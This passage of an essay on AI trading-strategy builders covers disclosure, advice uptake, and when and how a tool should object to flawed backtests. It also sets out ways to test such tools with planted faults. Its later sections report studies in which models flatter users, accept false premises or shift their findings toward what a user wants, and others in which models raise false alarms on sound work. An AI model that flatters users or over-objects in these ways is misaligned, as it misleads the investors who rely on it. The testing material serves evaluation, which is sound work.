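Participants in the second group knew that the bank had a financial interest in their choice, but they followed the chatbot about as readily as those in the first. They didn't know which fund the bank would profit from, so this disclosure was fairly weak. However, Greubel and colleagues cite an experiment by Salvi and others in which explicitly disclosing that products were sponsored didn't significantly reduce a chatbot's influence either.

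This is probably the best argument for deference, because it gives users a reason to distrust even a well-argued objection. But a conflict of interest can also favor deference. A broker that earns money when customers trade will profit from building every strategy without comment, including the bad ones. The advisers who encouraged clients to chase returns were also giving them what they wanted.

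A firm can reduce the risk by separating objections from sales. If its tool points out that a backtest omits three failed companies but doesn't recommend a product, the firm has little opportunity to steer the user. The firm could still object selectively, for example mostly to strategies that rarely trade. An auditor could detect this by checking whether the tool objects more often to strategies that earn the firm less. Herweg, quoted by the University of Bayreuth (2026), similarly argues that transparency about the use of AI isn't enough and that providers should have to monitor and audit its advice.

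### Whether investors take advice

Even an honest objection doesn't help a user who ignores it, and the best-known field study of free advice is discouraging. In 2009, one of Germany's largest brokerages offered advice to about 8,000 randomly chosen customers, first by email and then by phone. The advice came from commercial portfolio software that didn't favour high-commission products. Following it would have cut the share of German stocks in customers' portfolios from 52% to 31% and moved much of the money into index funds.

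*Is Unbiased Financial Advice to Retail Investors Sufficient?* (Bhattacharya, Hackethal and colleagues, 2012) reports that only about 5% of customers, or roughly 400 people, accepted an offer of unbiased financial advice. Most of them followed none of the recommendations, and more than a third acted against the advice, buying securities that weren't recommended and selling ones they had been advised to keep. The customers who had done worst in the past were among the least likely to accept. The paper concludes that those who obtained the advice didn't improve their portfolios' efficiency by much.

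This is strong evidence against relying on a "get a second opinion" button, which is roughly what deferring to users and criticizing only on request would mean. The people who most need criticism may be the least likely to ask for it. *AI Financial Advice* (2026) identifies a similar problem with language models, whose advice depends partly on the questions people ask.

The study is weaker evidence against objections that appear while the user is building a strategy, because users don't have to sign up to see them. Following the German advice was also much more demanding than reading one sentence about a backtest before activating a strategy. It meant replacing 75% of a portfolio on average, although these customers already turned over about 70% a year.

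### Trials with AI advisers

People seem more willing to act on advice from an AI, at least in experiments. Of those who revised their portfolios in the South Korean trial, 95% moved towards the recommendation, on average about half the way. This changed how much risk they took, but didn't detectably change their Sharpe ratios, which measure return relative to risk. Adding a short explanation to the recommendation made no detectable difference, which suggests that users may not respond to reasons. Participants who wrongly believed that their own portfolio was better than the AI's in every respect revised as much as others, but moved less in the direction of the advice. Users who are attached to a thesis may do the same.

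AI advice can be easier to accept when a person has reviewed it. *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) describes a field experiment with a large savings bank that compared advice from an AI alone with AI advice that a banker had reviewed. According to HEC Paris, the experiment covered 137 customers, who followed the advice more closely when a banker was involved. The bankers didn't necessarily lower the quality of the advice. However, the sample was small, and a tool that builds thousands of strategies a month can't have a banker review each one.

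The second study by Ross and colleagues is the trial that comes closest to testing an objection. Participants rated ten statements without knowing that all were misconceptions, for example about predicting markets from past performance. Each participant then explained why they found their highest-rated statement compelling. One group talked to a chatbot instructed to change their minds, and another talked to a chatbot that only engaged with the belief. A third group wrote down their own reasons, and a fourth did an unrelated task.

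The chatbot that tried to correct people reduced their belief by 49 points relative to the unrelated task. The chatbot that only engaged had no detectable effect on average, but 27.6% of the people who talked to it strengthened their belief by at least five points, compared with 10.8% after the unrelated task. If this applies to investing, a tool that chats pleasantly about a thesis while building it could make users more confident in bad ideas.

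The 49-point figure is probably too high. The researchers excluded 24% of the people assigned to the corrective chatbot, compared with 1% to 5% in the other groups, partly because only the corrective group had to send enough messages on the topic to be included. People who were unwilling to argue may also have been unwilling to change their minds. But even if none of those excluded had changed their view, the average effect would still be around 37 points. The comparison between the chatbots is less reliable, because only the corrective one held a conversation of several turns, which may explain part of its advantage.

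In an earlier study from the same paper, the effect of correction was still detectable ten days later among the participants who returned. But these results only cover what people said they believed, and no one traded. The misconceptions also had known answers, so it was reasonable to instruct the chatbot to argue against them. Nobody knows whether a thesis about chip margins is right, so a tool should try to inform the user of a fault rather than win the argument. It would probably change the user's beliefs less than the chatbot did, and sometimes it shouldn't change them at all.

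### What developers want from their models

The companies whose models power many of these tools have published principles relevant to both sides of the dispute. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* describes the Model Spec, the company's public framework for how its models should behave, as defining how models follow instructions and "respect user freedom", among other things. The Decoder's *OpenAI is thinking about a "grown-up mode"* quotes OpenAI as wanting a "firm sounding board" and not "a sponge that doles out praise". The February 2025 version of the Model Spec also allows a model to "politely push back" when a request conflicts with the user's best interests, which would cover an objection that the user didn't ask for.

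Anthropic's current constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, plays a similar role. According to Anthropic, it holds that good guidance should be honest and "preserve user autonomy". The company also wants Claude to speak frankly and "give praise proportional to the merit of ideas". A brokerage that builds on either company's models adds its own instructions, so its product may not follow these principles. They are still a useful standard because neither developer treats respect for the user's choice as a reason to withhold criticism.

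Suppose a user asks for a portfolio of AI leaders, and the tool finds that most of the backtest's gains come from hindsight. The tool can explain this flaw, build the portfolio as requested and let the user decide whether to activate it. The explanation corrects the false impression the chart would otherwise give, and the user keeps a lawful choice that a refusal would take away.

If the tool objects but still builds the strategy, some users will ignore the objection. Refusal wouldn't stop them either, because they could buy the same shares by hand in a few minutes, possibly without ever learning what was wrong with the backtest. Refusal makes more sense when the strategy would harm other people, such as a plan to push up the price of a thinly traded share and sell it to latecomers. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* allows for this by balancing user autonomy with precautions against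 "facilitating harm or abuse". A bad bet on chipmakers with the user's own savings doesn't fall into that category.

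## What an objection matched to the evidence would say

A tool that explains a flaw and then builds the strategy anyway has to decide which flaws to mention and how strongly. The procedure described here is a proposal that nobody has tested as a whole, though most of its steps already exist in research software or in a product.

### Before the first chart

The tool first asks the user to state the thesis in a way that evidence could show to be wrong. QuantConnect's *Research Guide*, written for people who code their own trading algorithms, recommends a sentence of the form "a change in this cause leads to that effect". For the chip example, the user might write that chipmakers with gross margins above 50% will beat other chipmakers because investors underestimate how long high margins last. The user then states what would change their mind, such as finding that these firms did no better than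 other chipmakers over the past ten years. The tool saves both answers, along with the cut-off, the benchmark and the dates, before it shows any results.

This effort makes a good result count for more because, as Gençay points out, a single hypothesis fixed before testing needs almost no correction for luck. The hypothesis can still be wrong. Gençay ran a personal trading system for gold through the same tests as the AI's strategies and counted it as one version. It gained 34% from 2007 to 2016, then lost 13% from 2017 to 2025, while gold rose 257%. Counting the system as one version also seems generous, since a trader has presumably refined it over the years.

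Writing down reasons for a belief may also strengthen it. In the study by Ross and colleagues, one group only wrote out why they found a financial misconception compelling. About 20% of them came to believe it more strongly, nearly twice the share among people who did an unrelated task, although the group's average belief didn't detectably change. This is a reason to ask what would refute the thesis as well as why it should work. It is unknown whether asking what would refute it cancels the effect of asking why it should work.

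### Counting, holding back data and checking for hindsight

From then on, the tool logs every version, including any that an AI agent tries without showing the user. It needs a rule for what counts as a try, and researchers disagree about this. The trading study *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026) fixed its main strategies in advance but still corrected their results for all 545 trials in the project's log, most of which measured things like prediction accuracy instead of trading returns. With only 139 days of test data, the Sharpe ratio expected from luck for one strategy was 0.26 per day, or about 4 per year, which hardly any real strategy could beat.

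For a retail tool, it seems fairer to count every test that used the same data and could have influenced the final version. Rerunning a strategy to fix a typing error wouldn't count, but comparing five cut-offs would count as five tests, before any adjustment for their similarity.

Since 2019, QuantConnect's research panel has shown how many backtests a user has run on a project, how many parameters the strategy has and how many hours the user has spent on it. The panel labels up to 30 backtests "Likely Not Overfit", 30 to 70 "Possibly Overfitting" and more than 70 "Probably Overfitting", but it doesn't stop anyone from continuing.

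Of the products discussed here, this comes closest to the proposed procedure, and it appears where the user is working. But the bands don't depend on the backtest's length or result. If a user tested 30 independent versions of a worthless strategy, the best would have an average Sharpe ratio of about 0.9 in a five-year backtest and 2.1 in a one-year backtest, and both would fall in the reassuring band. QuantConnect could reasonably reply that many of a user's 30 runs fix bugs or barely change the strategy. A tool that stores each version's returns could check this.

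The tool also hides the most recent two years of data from both the user and the model, then lets the user test one final version of the strategy on them. On QuantConnect, team managers can similarly require every backtest to end a set number of months before the present. Two years is too short to decide whether a strategy works, because one with a true Sharpe ratio of 0.3 relative to its benchmark would trail that benchmark over two years about a third of the time. The hidden data are more useful for exposing a strategy that fails completely on new prices.

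To check for hindsight, the tool compares the backtest period with the date it chose the stocks and with the language model's training cutoff. It can also prevent some errors by design. Gençay argues that telling a model to avoid future information is a weak safeguard. In Gençay's study, the model instead had a fixed menu of inputs, none of which used future prices, so it couldn't write a rule that depended on the next day's return. Some hindsight remained because the study drew its stocks from a current list of companies. Gençay disclosed this, and a commercial tool could disclose any similar limitation on the chart.

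Finally, the tool asks when the user will need the money, what share of their savings is involved and whether their income depends on the same industry. It then shows the possible loss in dollars. Some users will need to see this. *Beyond disclosure for high-risk investments* (Hayes, Gilchrist and colleagues, 2022) cites a survey for the FCA, the UK's financial regulator, in which 45% of new self-directed investors didn't know they could lose some money by investing.

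### Four levels of response

Every backtest should come with a short caption giving the number of versions and the main result. Beyond that, the tool chooses one of four responses.

| Response | When to use it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Build silently | The checks find no fault that would change what the user should expect | One version, tested on a historical list of companies, with 3% of the user's savings |
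| Build with a note | The evidence is weaker than the chart suggests, but the user can afford the loss | The best of 45 versions, or a backtest that leaves out failed companies |
| Ask a question first | Only the user knows the answer, and it could change what the tool should build | "Do you need this money before next summer?" |
| Decline to automate with real money | The strategy can't trade as tested, would break the law, or risks money the user has said they can't lose | A rule that needs tomorrow's price, or next month's rent in a triple-leveraged fund |

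A firm would have to choose exact thresholds. It could start by adding a note when luck alone would match the result more than 10% of the time, then adjust that figure once it has data on how often the notes are right.

Weak statistical evidence should never trigger the fourth response. It can take more than a decade of data to clearly distinguish a good strategy from a lucky one, so a tool that required proof would reject most sound strategies along with the bad ones.

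The rent example is the most debatable, because the rent is the user's money too. But the user has told the tool the fact that makes the strategy unsuitable, and automation would keep trading while they were asleep or at work. The tool would decline only to automate the strategy. It could still run the strategy with pretend money, and the user could still place the trades by hand.

If several checks fail, the tool should use the strongest response that applies but mention only the one or two faults that matter most. A user who receives nine objections may overlook the one about investing money needed for rent.

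### Two users with the same Sharpe ratio

Suppose the two users from earlier, who each have a five-year backtest with a Sharpe ratio of 1.0, are both testing a chip strategy. Each ratio is calculated from returns in excess of other chipmakers' returns, so a strategy with no merit has a true ratio of zero. The first user tested one version, while the second tested 45 independent versions and kept the best. The 45 ratios averaged zero, with a standard deviation of 0.45. Neither backtest has a problem with hindsight, and both users can afford the loss.

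The first user's strategy needs no objection, so the tool builds it and shows this caption:

> You tested one version of this strategy. Its Sharpe ratio against other chipmakers was 1.0 over five years, which luck alone would match about 1% of the time. Its future ratio will probably be lower, because results this good usually include some luck. A rough estimate of the true ratio is 0.3, assuming that most ideas of this kind have little or no advantage. At that level, the strategy would trail other chipmakers in about four years out of ten.

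The second user gets a note before activation:

> This is the best of 45 versions you tested. If none of them had any real advantage, the best would still have a Sharpe ratio of about 1.0 on average, so this result doesn't show that the strategy works. The differences between your versions' results are also about as large as luck alone would produce. Your idea may still be right. You can test this version once on the two years of data you haven't seen, or activate it now.

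The 0.3 in the first message is a shrinkage estimate, which pulls a surprising result towards what is normal for similar ideas. It requires a prior, an assumption about those ideas before seeing the result. Here the assumption is that their true Sharpe ratios follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.3. The variance of the true ratios is then 0.3² = 0.09, and the variance of the measurement error over five years is 1/5 = 0.20. The estimate is

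1.0 × 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.20) = 0.31

Under this assumption, the true ratio has about an 89% chance of being above zero, but only about a 22% chance of being above 0.5.

The prior is partly a guess. *How should you discount your backtest PnL?* (2019) describes Sharpe ratios of 0.3 to 0.5 as common among commodity trading advisers, professional managers who trade futures. If the prior has a standard deviation of 0.3, about one idea in six would have a true ratio above 0.3, and one in twenty would exceed 0.5. That may be too optimistic for ideas typed into an app. A standard deviation of 0.2 would reduce the estimate to 0.17, and one of 0.5 would raise it to 0.56. A brokerage could replace the guess with its own customers' live results, provided it included the strategies they abandoned.

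The true ratio of the second user's strategy is harder to estimate. Subtracting the 1.0 expected from luck gives zero, which may be too low. *Post-Selection Estimation of Sharpe Ratios* (Pav, 2026) tested this method and several others in simulations with 10 to 1,000 strategies and two to eight years of data. When the strategies' true ratios followed a normal distribution, the method's estimates were too low on average, because a search through strategies that really differ finds some that are better as well as some that are luckier.

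The method that did best overall was the James-Stein estimator, which pulls the best version's result towards the average of all the versions. For k versions tested over y years, it is

estimate = average + s × (best − average)

where s = 1 − (k − 2) / (y × the sum of squared differences from the average), or zero if that is negative. The less the versions differ, the closer s is to zero. For the second user, s is about 0.03, so the estimate is also about 0.03. If the standard deviation across the 45 versions had been 0.54 instead of 0.45, the estimate would have been 0.33, slightly more than the first user's.

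So the tool should store the results of the versions the user discarded as well as the count. Even then the estimate is rough, because with 45 versions a difference between 0.45 and 0.54 is just within what chance could produce. Pav also found that other methods did better when strategies fell into two groups, one good and one bad. The second message therefore describes how much the versions differ instead of giving an exact estimate.

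### Why the deflated Sharpe ratio isn't the chance of success

The deflated Sharpe ratio is about 0.99 for the first user and 0.50 for the second. Both figures are easy to misread as the chance that the strategy works. *Systematic Asset Allocation using Flexible Views for South African Markets* (2019) makes this mistake when it describes its result as a "40% chance" that the strategy's true Sharpe ratio is above zero. The confusion is common enough that *How to Use the Sharpe Ratio*, by López de Prado, Lipton and Zoonekynd, includes treating a p-value as the probability that an investment works in its list of five major errors.

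The second user's 0.50 means that a strategy whose true ratio was exactly 1.0, the luck threshold, would do worse than this backtest half the time. The calculation assumes a true ratio and gives the likelihood of the data. The user wants to know how likely the strategy is to be good given the data, which also depends on how common good strategies are.

Suppose that every idea is either worthless or has a true Sharpe ratio of 0.6. A good idea is then about eight times as likely as a worthless one to produce a five-year Sharpe ratio of 1.0. The first user's strategy has an 89% chance of being good if half of all ideas are good, but only a 30% chance if one in twenty is. Its deflated Sharpe ratio is 0.99 in both cases. *Conditional inference on the asset with maximum Sharpe ratio* (2019) illustrates the same distinction with a diagram of a trader's search. In the diagram, the chance that a strategy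 which passed the test is bad depends partly on how often the trader starts with only bad ideas.

A tool could still use the deflated Sharpe ratio internally to decide when to add a note. Showing it to users as a percentage would probably mislead most of them.

### Different faults need different objections

The tool can be most direct about a factual error. Composer's tutorial has the wrong launch date for the bitcoin fund, and the tool could give the correct date, link to the fund's announcement and offer to rerun the test. If an error affects the choice of companies, the tool should ask before it builds anything. It should also let the user dispute the correction, because the user may know about a merger or a restated profit figure that isn't yet in the tool's data.

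The tool can say much less about whether the market has already priced in a belief. Composer cites a growth-stock fund that beat the S&P 500 by almost two percentage points a year from 2005 to 2021. The backtest is accurate, but it doesn't show whether growth stocks will keep outperforming if bought at today's prices. For a user's chip stocks, the tool could compare their P/E ratios with those of other chipmakers and with their own past ratios, then ask, "What do you expect that these prices don't already reflect?" An expensive stock can still be a good buy, so the tool can't determine from these ratios whether the belief is priced in.

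An objection to weak statistical evidence should not claim that the thesis is wrong. For the second user, "this backtest can't distinguish your idea from luck" is accurate, but "your idea doesn't work" isn't. The tool should also disclose that its count may be incomplete.

An objection that the user can't afford a loss has to hold even if they are right about everything else. If they are investing a $20,000 house deposit due in June, the tool can point out that a 50% fall would leave $10,000, and that a correct five-year forecast wouldn't help them in June. It shouldn't mention how many versions of the strategy were backtested, because even a strong backtest wouldn't make the loss affordable.

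*DIALECTIC* (2026), a research system for venture capital, offers a useful model for wording objections. It uses a language model to write arguments for and against investing in a start-up. Its instructions call for two or three sentences per argument, backed by specific data, and include the warning "Lack of data is not a good contra argument." This rule is sensible for objections to a thesis, since many good ideas have no track record, but it doesn't apply to objections to the evidence, where having only one year of data may be the problem.

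The system also asks the model for a set number of arguments against each company, so a sound investment gets as many objections as a poor one. That is fine for professionals who expect a debate and read both sides, but a retail tool needs to be able to report that it found nothing wrong.

### What makes people reconsider

A correct objection can still fail to change anyone's mind. Psychologists have long tried a remedy called "consider the opposite", in which people explain why their expectation might be wrong. Kadous, Krische and Sedor (2006) tested the version closest to investing in *Using counter-explanation to limit analysts' forecast optimism*. In two experiments, explaining why managers' plans could fail made analysts less optimistic about a company, but only under some conditions. It is probably better to ask a user for one or two reasons a strategy might fail than for ten, because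 someone who struggles to think of the tenth may take that as a sign that the strategy is sound.

The alternative doesn't have to be the opposite of what the user believes. Hirt and Markman (1995), in *Multiple Explanation*, ran three experiments in which people explained hypothetical outcomes of an event. Considering any plausible alternative made their judgements less biased. A user who expects high-margin chipmakers to win may resist imagining that they will lose, but could more easily imagine that all chipmakers rise together, whatever their margins. This alternative is also more useful because the tool can test it straight away.

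Another approach is to appoint a devil's advocate to argue against the group. According to the research review in *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026), people given this role can struggle to argue for points they don't believe, and their arguments become superficial or less persuasive. Someone who really disagrees doesn't have that problem. The review also describes an experiment in which an AI devil's advocate challenged groups predicting risks. It improved their decisions under the right conditions, and the groups examined the information more carefully.

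A language model that objects because its instructions require it to is much like the appointed advocate. An objection that appears only when a check fails is closer to sincere dissent, because its presence is evidence about the strategy.

The FCA's experiments are more relevant to the design of the "ask first" response, although the participants were a representative sample of the public and no real money was involved. In the UK, people must declare that they are wealthy or experienced enough before they can see promotions for certain high-risk investments. *To certify or not to certify* (Gilchrist, Hayes and colleagues, 2022) tested ways to discourage false declarations. More than half of the control group declared that they qualified, but only 16% of people in a separate survey said they did.

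The researchers added one obstacle at a time, starting with yes/no boxes for the criteria. Next, people had to enter evidence, such as their income, in a box that rejected any figure contradicting their claim. Later versions added simpler text, a 15-second wait and a page of risks. The yes/no boxes and the evidence requirement both reduced declarations, but the evidence requirement had most of the effect. The wait had no visible effect, but it was tested only on people who already had to supply evidence, so it might have had an effect on its own.

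This suggests that a question works better when the user has to answer it with a fact. "When do you need this money?" is harder to click through than "Do you understand the risks?", and the tool can compare the answer with the strategy. But only 77% of participants completed the experiment when they had to provide evidence, and Hayes and colleagues acknowledge that the request may have worked partly because it made the process harder. A strategy builder that asked for an essay before every backtest would reduce good investments as well as bad ones.

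In another FCA experiment, with 4,008 participants, a short summary of the main risks improved understanding more than extra clicks and typing did. If the same is true of strategy builders, a note that explains the fault will help users more than a second confirmation button.

Longer delays can lead people to take more risk, though they might also give excitement time to fade. In *Time Delay and Investment Decisions* (2020), an experiment in Tanzania, people planned how to divide money between a safe and a risky asset. They put 3% more of their money into the risky asset when the plan would take effect after a week, and about 11% more when it would take effect after four weeks. The experiment couldn't show why. Participants knew about the delay when they made their plan, which is different from being asked to confirm a plan they had already made.

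Britain requires a pause of the second kind for cryptoassets. According to Blockworks' *UK Regulator’s New Crypto Rules Include ‘Cooling-off Period’ for Investors*, a firm can't send a consumer a direct offer until the consumer confirms the request at least 24 hours after making it. A strategy builder could use the same rule for borderline cases at the fourth level, automating the strategy only if the user still wanted it the next day. The details would matter, because the FCA's review of how firms apply such rules, *Financial Promotions for high-risk investments*, criticizes firms that make it harder to leave than to proceed, for example by asking "are you sure?" only of customers who want to leave.

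The largest measured effects come from counterarguments written by AI. Ross and colleagues also had people discuss both a financial misconception and a neutral statement with a chatbot. Belief in the misconception fell by about 30 points more than belief in the neutral statement, on a scale from −100 to 100. On average, people moved towards neutrality instead of adopting the opposite view, which is roughly what an objection to weak evidence should achieve. Ross and colleagues cite a similar study by Thomas Costello and colleagues, in which conversations with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by about 20%, and the effect lasted for at least two months.

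The researchers gave the chatbot finance professors' reasoning about each misconception, so it didn't have to work out the correct answer. A strategy builder can likewise give its model the results of the checks it runs. This matters most for beginners, who may be the least likely to notice if the tool's objection is wrong. After accounting for how strongly people held the belief, those with below-average financial sophistication changed their minds by about 23 points more than those with above-average sophistication, and they generally found the chatbot more credible.

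## How to test whether a tool objects when it should

One strategy's profits are poor evidence that a tool was wrong to object, though a user who ignores the objection and then makes money will probably conclude that it was. The t-statistic of a strategy's returns is roughly its Sharpe ratio times the square root of the number of years, so a strategy with a true ratio of 0.5 needs (2 / 0.5)² = 16 years for its expected t-statistic to reach 2. Even then, its actual t-statistic has only about an even chance of being 2 or higher. Over a single year, such a strategy beats the risk-free rate about 69% of the time, compared with 50% for a worthless one.

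An objection can be correct even when the strategy succeeds. A tool that points out that a backtest omits three failed companies is still right if the portfolio then gains 30%. In *Evaluating Investment Logic in Large Language Models* (2026), four of five models beat an expert benchmark on profit, but the quality of their reasoning varied widely. Published profits may also be overstated, since Zhang found that half of the trading tests in the audit deducted no costs.

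Averages over many strategies are more informative than the result of one. Suppose a platform compares 1,000 strategies that its tool objected to with 1,000 that it didn't. If the strategies were all independent, the difference in average Sharpe ratio after one year would have a standard error of about 0.04. But if most of them hold the same famous technology shares, each thousand might amount to only 20 independent strategies, and the standard error would be 0.32. A firm that wants an answer within weeks therefore has to test its tool on cases whose faults it already knows.

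### Planting the faults

A tester can plant a fault in the prices, in the facts behind a thesis or in the backtest.

In *Spurious Predictability in Financial Machine Learning*, Nikolopoulos (2026) audits a whole research process by running it on simulated markets where nobody can predict returns. The simulated prices can keep awkward features of real ones, such as calm and turbulent spells. A process that systematically reports significant profits in these markets fails the audit, whatever it found in real data. One simulation includes bid-ask bounce, where the recorded price flips between what buyers offer and what sellers ask, creating a pattern that looks profitable but that nobody could trade on. The same audit could be used on an AI strategy builder, but it would need many runs because even an honest process will sometimes find a significant result by luck. Nikolopoulos warns that standard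 tests produce such false positives too often when they have only about a year of data.

The tester also needs markets with a real edge, because otherwise a tool that rejects everything would pass. In the chip example, suppose the high-margin portfolio's return relative to other chipmakers has a volatility of 10% a year. Adding 6% a year to that return, or about 0.024% a day, gives it a true Sharpe ratio of 0.6.

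Whether an objection to this strategy is correct depends on how much history the tool receives. With five years of prices, about 9% of worthless strategies would show a ratio of 0.6 or more, so the tool would have good reason to call the evidence inconclusive. With 30 simulated years, 0.6 is 3.3 standard errors above zero, and the same objection would be a false alarm. The answer key should reflect what the tool could infer from the data it received, even though the tester knows more.

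A false claim planted to test a tool has to be clearly false. *BrokenMath* (2025) criticizes earlier tests of sycophancy in mathematics for using ambiguous or contradictory questions instead of well-posed statements that are wrong. "This company has excellent margins" is a bad test item because people can reasonably disagree about it. "Its gross margin rose in each of the past five years" is a good one if the company's filings show a rise in only four.

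*The Yes-Bias in LLM Reasoning* tests models on deliberately contradictory problems, built from a generator of school-level maths questions. GPT 5.2, on its high reasoning setting, was sycophantic on 36% of them, and on 70% once the researchers excluded samples where the model wasn't competent enough. Contradictions seem a better test of instructions than of theses. If a user asks for ten chipmakers with margins above 60% and only six exist, the tool should mention this instead of quietly adding four others. The jump from 36% to 70% also suggests first checking that the tool can find a company's margins when asked directly, since otherwise a failure to object could come from ignorance instead of agreement.

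*Can LLMs Catch a Rigged Backtest?* (Ulesov, Smirnov and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest existing example of a test with planted backtest errors. Its benchmark contains 48 flawed backtests, six for each of eight faults, including look-ahead bias, survivorship bias and unrealistic trading costs. Each is paired with a sound backtest that has the same strategy, dates and code style but differs in one detail of method. The benchmark doesn't cover the thesis behind a backtest, so someone would still have to write those cases.

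Those cases should come in pairs too. For example, "its gross margin rose in each of the past five years" would be paired with "its gross margin rose in four of the past five years". If the flawed theses were all excited messages about leveraged funds and the sound ones were calm messages about dividends, a tool could score well by reacting to tone.

A firm could also test whether its tool recognizes a bad research plan before anyone runs a backtest. *SoundnessBench* (2026) does this for scientific research with 1,099 proposals, 458 with low soundness scores and 641 with high ones. The model sees the hypothesis and the planned experiments, but not the results, and judges whether the experiments could adequately test the hypothesis. The scores come from reviewers of the full papers, so the answer key is partly a matter of opinion, a problem a firm could avoid by planting faults in its test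 plans.

### Hits, false alarms and base rates

Suppose a firm tests its tool on 120 flawed theses and 80 sound ones, with these results:

| | Flawed | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool objects | 90 | 20 | 110 |
| Tool doesn't object | 30 | 60 | 90 |
| Total | 120 | 80 | 200 |

The hit rate is the share of flawed theses the tool objects to, here 90 of 120, or 75%. The false-alarm rate is the share of sound theses it objects to, here 20 of 80, or 25%. Of the tool's 110 objections, 90 (82%) are correct.

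Users would see a lower figure if fewer of their theses were flawed. If one thesis in five is flawed, 200 theses include 40 flawed ones and 160 sound ones. At the same rates, the tool objects to 30 of the flawed theses and 40 of the sound ones, so only 30 of its 70 objections are correct, or 43%. In general, if a share p of theses is flawed, the hit rate is h and the false-alarm rate is f,

share of objections that are correct = p × h / (p × h + (1 − p) × f)

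To make 80% of its objections correct when one thesis in five is flawed, the tool would have to cut its false-alarm rate from 25% to about 5% while still catching as many flawed theses. Measuring a rate that low requires many sound theses. If the tool objects to 4 of 80 sound theses, its measured rate is 5%, but the 95% range is 2% to 12%. If it objects to 20 of 400, the range narrows to between 3% and 8%.

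Nobody knows what share of real users' theses is flawed, and the share surely varies with the type of flaw. Backtests that leave out failed companies may be the norm on some platforms, while theses that misstate a company's margins may be rare. A firm could estimate these shares by having experts review a random sample of strategies.

A tool that objects to everything would be correct 60% of the time in the 200-thesis test. Its hit rate and false-alarm rate are both 100%, so subtracting the second from the first gives zero, compared with 50 points for the tool in the table. A tool that never objects also scores zero. Accuracy is a worse measure because, when one thesis in five is flawed, the tool that never objects judges 80% of theses correctly and the tool in the table only about 75%.

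Subtracting the two rates assumes that they matter equally, which they may not. Ulesov and colleagues use the hit rate minus λ times the false-alarm rate, and report results for several values of λ. A firm could choose λ from its own estimates. If a correct objection saves a user B on average and a false alarm costs C, then

λ = (1 − p) × C / (p × B)

If one thesis in five is flawed and a correct objection helps users four times as much as a false alarm harms them, λ is 1 and the tool in the table scores 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. If the benefit and harm are equal instead, λ is 4 and the score is 0.75 − 1 = −0.25, so users would be better off if the tool never objected.

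The models that Ulesov and colleagues tested also differed mainly in how often they raised false alarms. This table shows how they did on backtests written as code.

| Model | Prompt | Hits | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Find any faults | 35 of 48 | 45 of 48 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | With a list of the eight faults | 48 of 48 | 10 of 48 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | With the list and a warning that sound backtests are common | 48 of 48 | 0 of 48 |
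| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | List and warning | 42 of 48 | 0 of 48 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | List and warning | 48 of 48 | 8 of 48 |
| GPT-4o mini | List and warning | 48 of 48 | 38 of 48 |

Without the list, DeepSeek objected to fewer flawed backtests than sound ones. In many of its false alarms, it cited the code that a careful researcher adds to prevent the fault. With the list and the warning, three of the four models caught every flawed backtest, but their false-alarm rates ranged from 0% to 79%.

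The list contained every fault the researchers had planted, so the perfect score doesn't show how well a tool would catch the other mistakes users will make. Without the list, DeepSeek found all six cases of survivorship bias in code but only one of the six in which the programmer had prepared the data using the whole sample, including later years. Zero false alarms in 48 is also compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to 7.4%. At that rate, if one backtest in five were flawed, 23% of objections would be wrong.

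When the researchers asked DeepSeek for a harsher review, it found no additional faults and raised more false alarms. It raised five when told to act as a sceptical reviewer and six as a risk manager, compared with none as an auditor.

Ordinary software may be better than a language model at finding some faults. *Look-Ahead-Freedom as Temporal Non-Interference* (2026) describes an automatic checker for look-ahead bias that caught every planted leak. It raised false alarms only on operations it couldn't see inside. A firm could run a checker and a language model on the same cases and use whichever does better for each fault.

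### Deciding what counts as an objection

A general disclaimer shouldn't count as a hit. *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (2026) uses a sensible rule for scoring financial advice, under which a recommendation still counts as an endorsement if the model adds "consult a financial advisor". The reply should also identify the planted fault. A tool that flags trading costs when the real problem is survivorship bias has both missed the fault and raised a false alarm.

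Ulesov and colleagues also check whether the model points to the right lines and proposes a relevant remedy. In its best condition, DeepSeek found the right lines in all 48 flawed programs but proposed an irrelevant remedy for six of them. A user who follows such advice could rerun the backtest without fixing the fault.

A yes-or-no verdict on each reply loses too much information. In *The Granularity Gap* (2026), an AI judge scored replies from Gemini models for the severity of their sycophancy and also gave each a yes-or-no verdict. In its verdicts, the judge flagged 96% of the replies at the two highest levels but only 6% of those at level 3, the scoring guide's level for substantive sycophancy. A reply that praises an investment thesis for three paragraphs and mentions the flaw in the last line might fall into that middle range. Graders could instead give each objection 0 to 4 points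 for how specific, prominent and accurate it is, and people should check a sample of the scores.

Staying neutral is different from objecting. *Large Language Models Outperform Humans in Fraud Detection* (Powdthavee, 2026) compared seven models advising on 12 investments with 1,201 people in the same role. The models endorsed none of the fraudulent investments, while people endorsed 13% to 14% of them. But the models endorsed low-risk investments, such as an index fund, only 44% of the time, compared with 78% for people. Counting every failure to endorse as an objection would give the models a false-alarm rate of 56% on the low-risk investments, even though they gave almost no warnings about them.

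Some finance benchmarks penalize models only for agreeing too much. *Beyond Knowledge to Agency* (2025) includes a scoring guide that deducts four points when a model implicitly accepts a false assumption and builds an analysis on it. A strategy builder might do the same with a flawed thesis. But none of the deductions listed under the same heading apply to a model that disputes a true assumption, so a test using this guide would also need cases where the thesis is sound.

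### The same thesis from three people

A tester can check for sycophancy by presenting the same thesis, with the same evidence, as the user's own, as a stranger's and as one the user doubts. The objections should be the same each time. If the tool objects to 60% of flawed theses when they are the user's own and 85% when the user doubts them, the 25-point gap measures how much the user's attitude affects the tool. The tester should repeat this with sound theses, because a tool may invent faults when the user expects them. None of the messages should mention expertise, which could be a legitimate reason to give the user's view more weight.

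*Intelligence Without Integrity* used a similar design on data with a known answer. It simulated 50 hospitals, some of which merged, with mergers raising prices by 7% to 10% in three departments and having no effect in the other three. The researchers gave fourteen models the same data and asked them to determine the effect of mergers, to show that prices rose, or to show that they didn't. The models that were most accurate under the neutral request were often the ones that moved furthest towards "no effect" when the user wanted that answer. The pattern held when the researchers relabelled the hospitals as shops. A tester could easily copy this check by relabelling chipmakers as drug companies.

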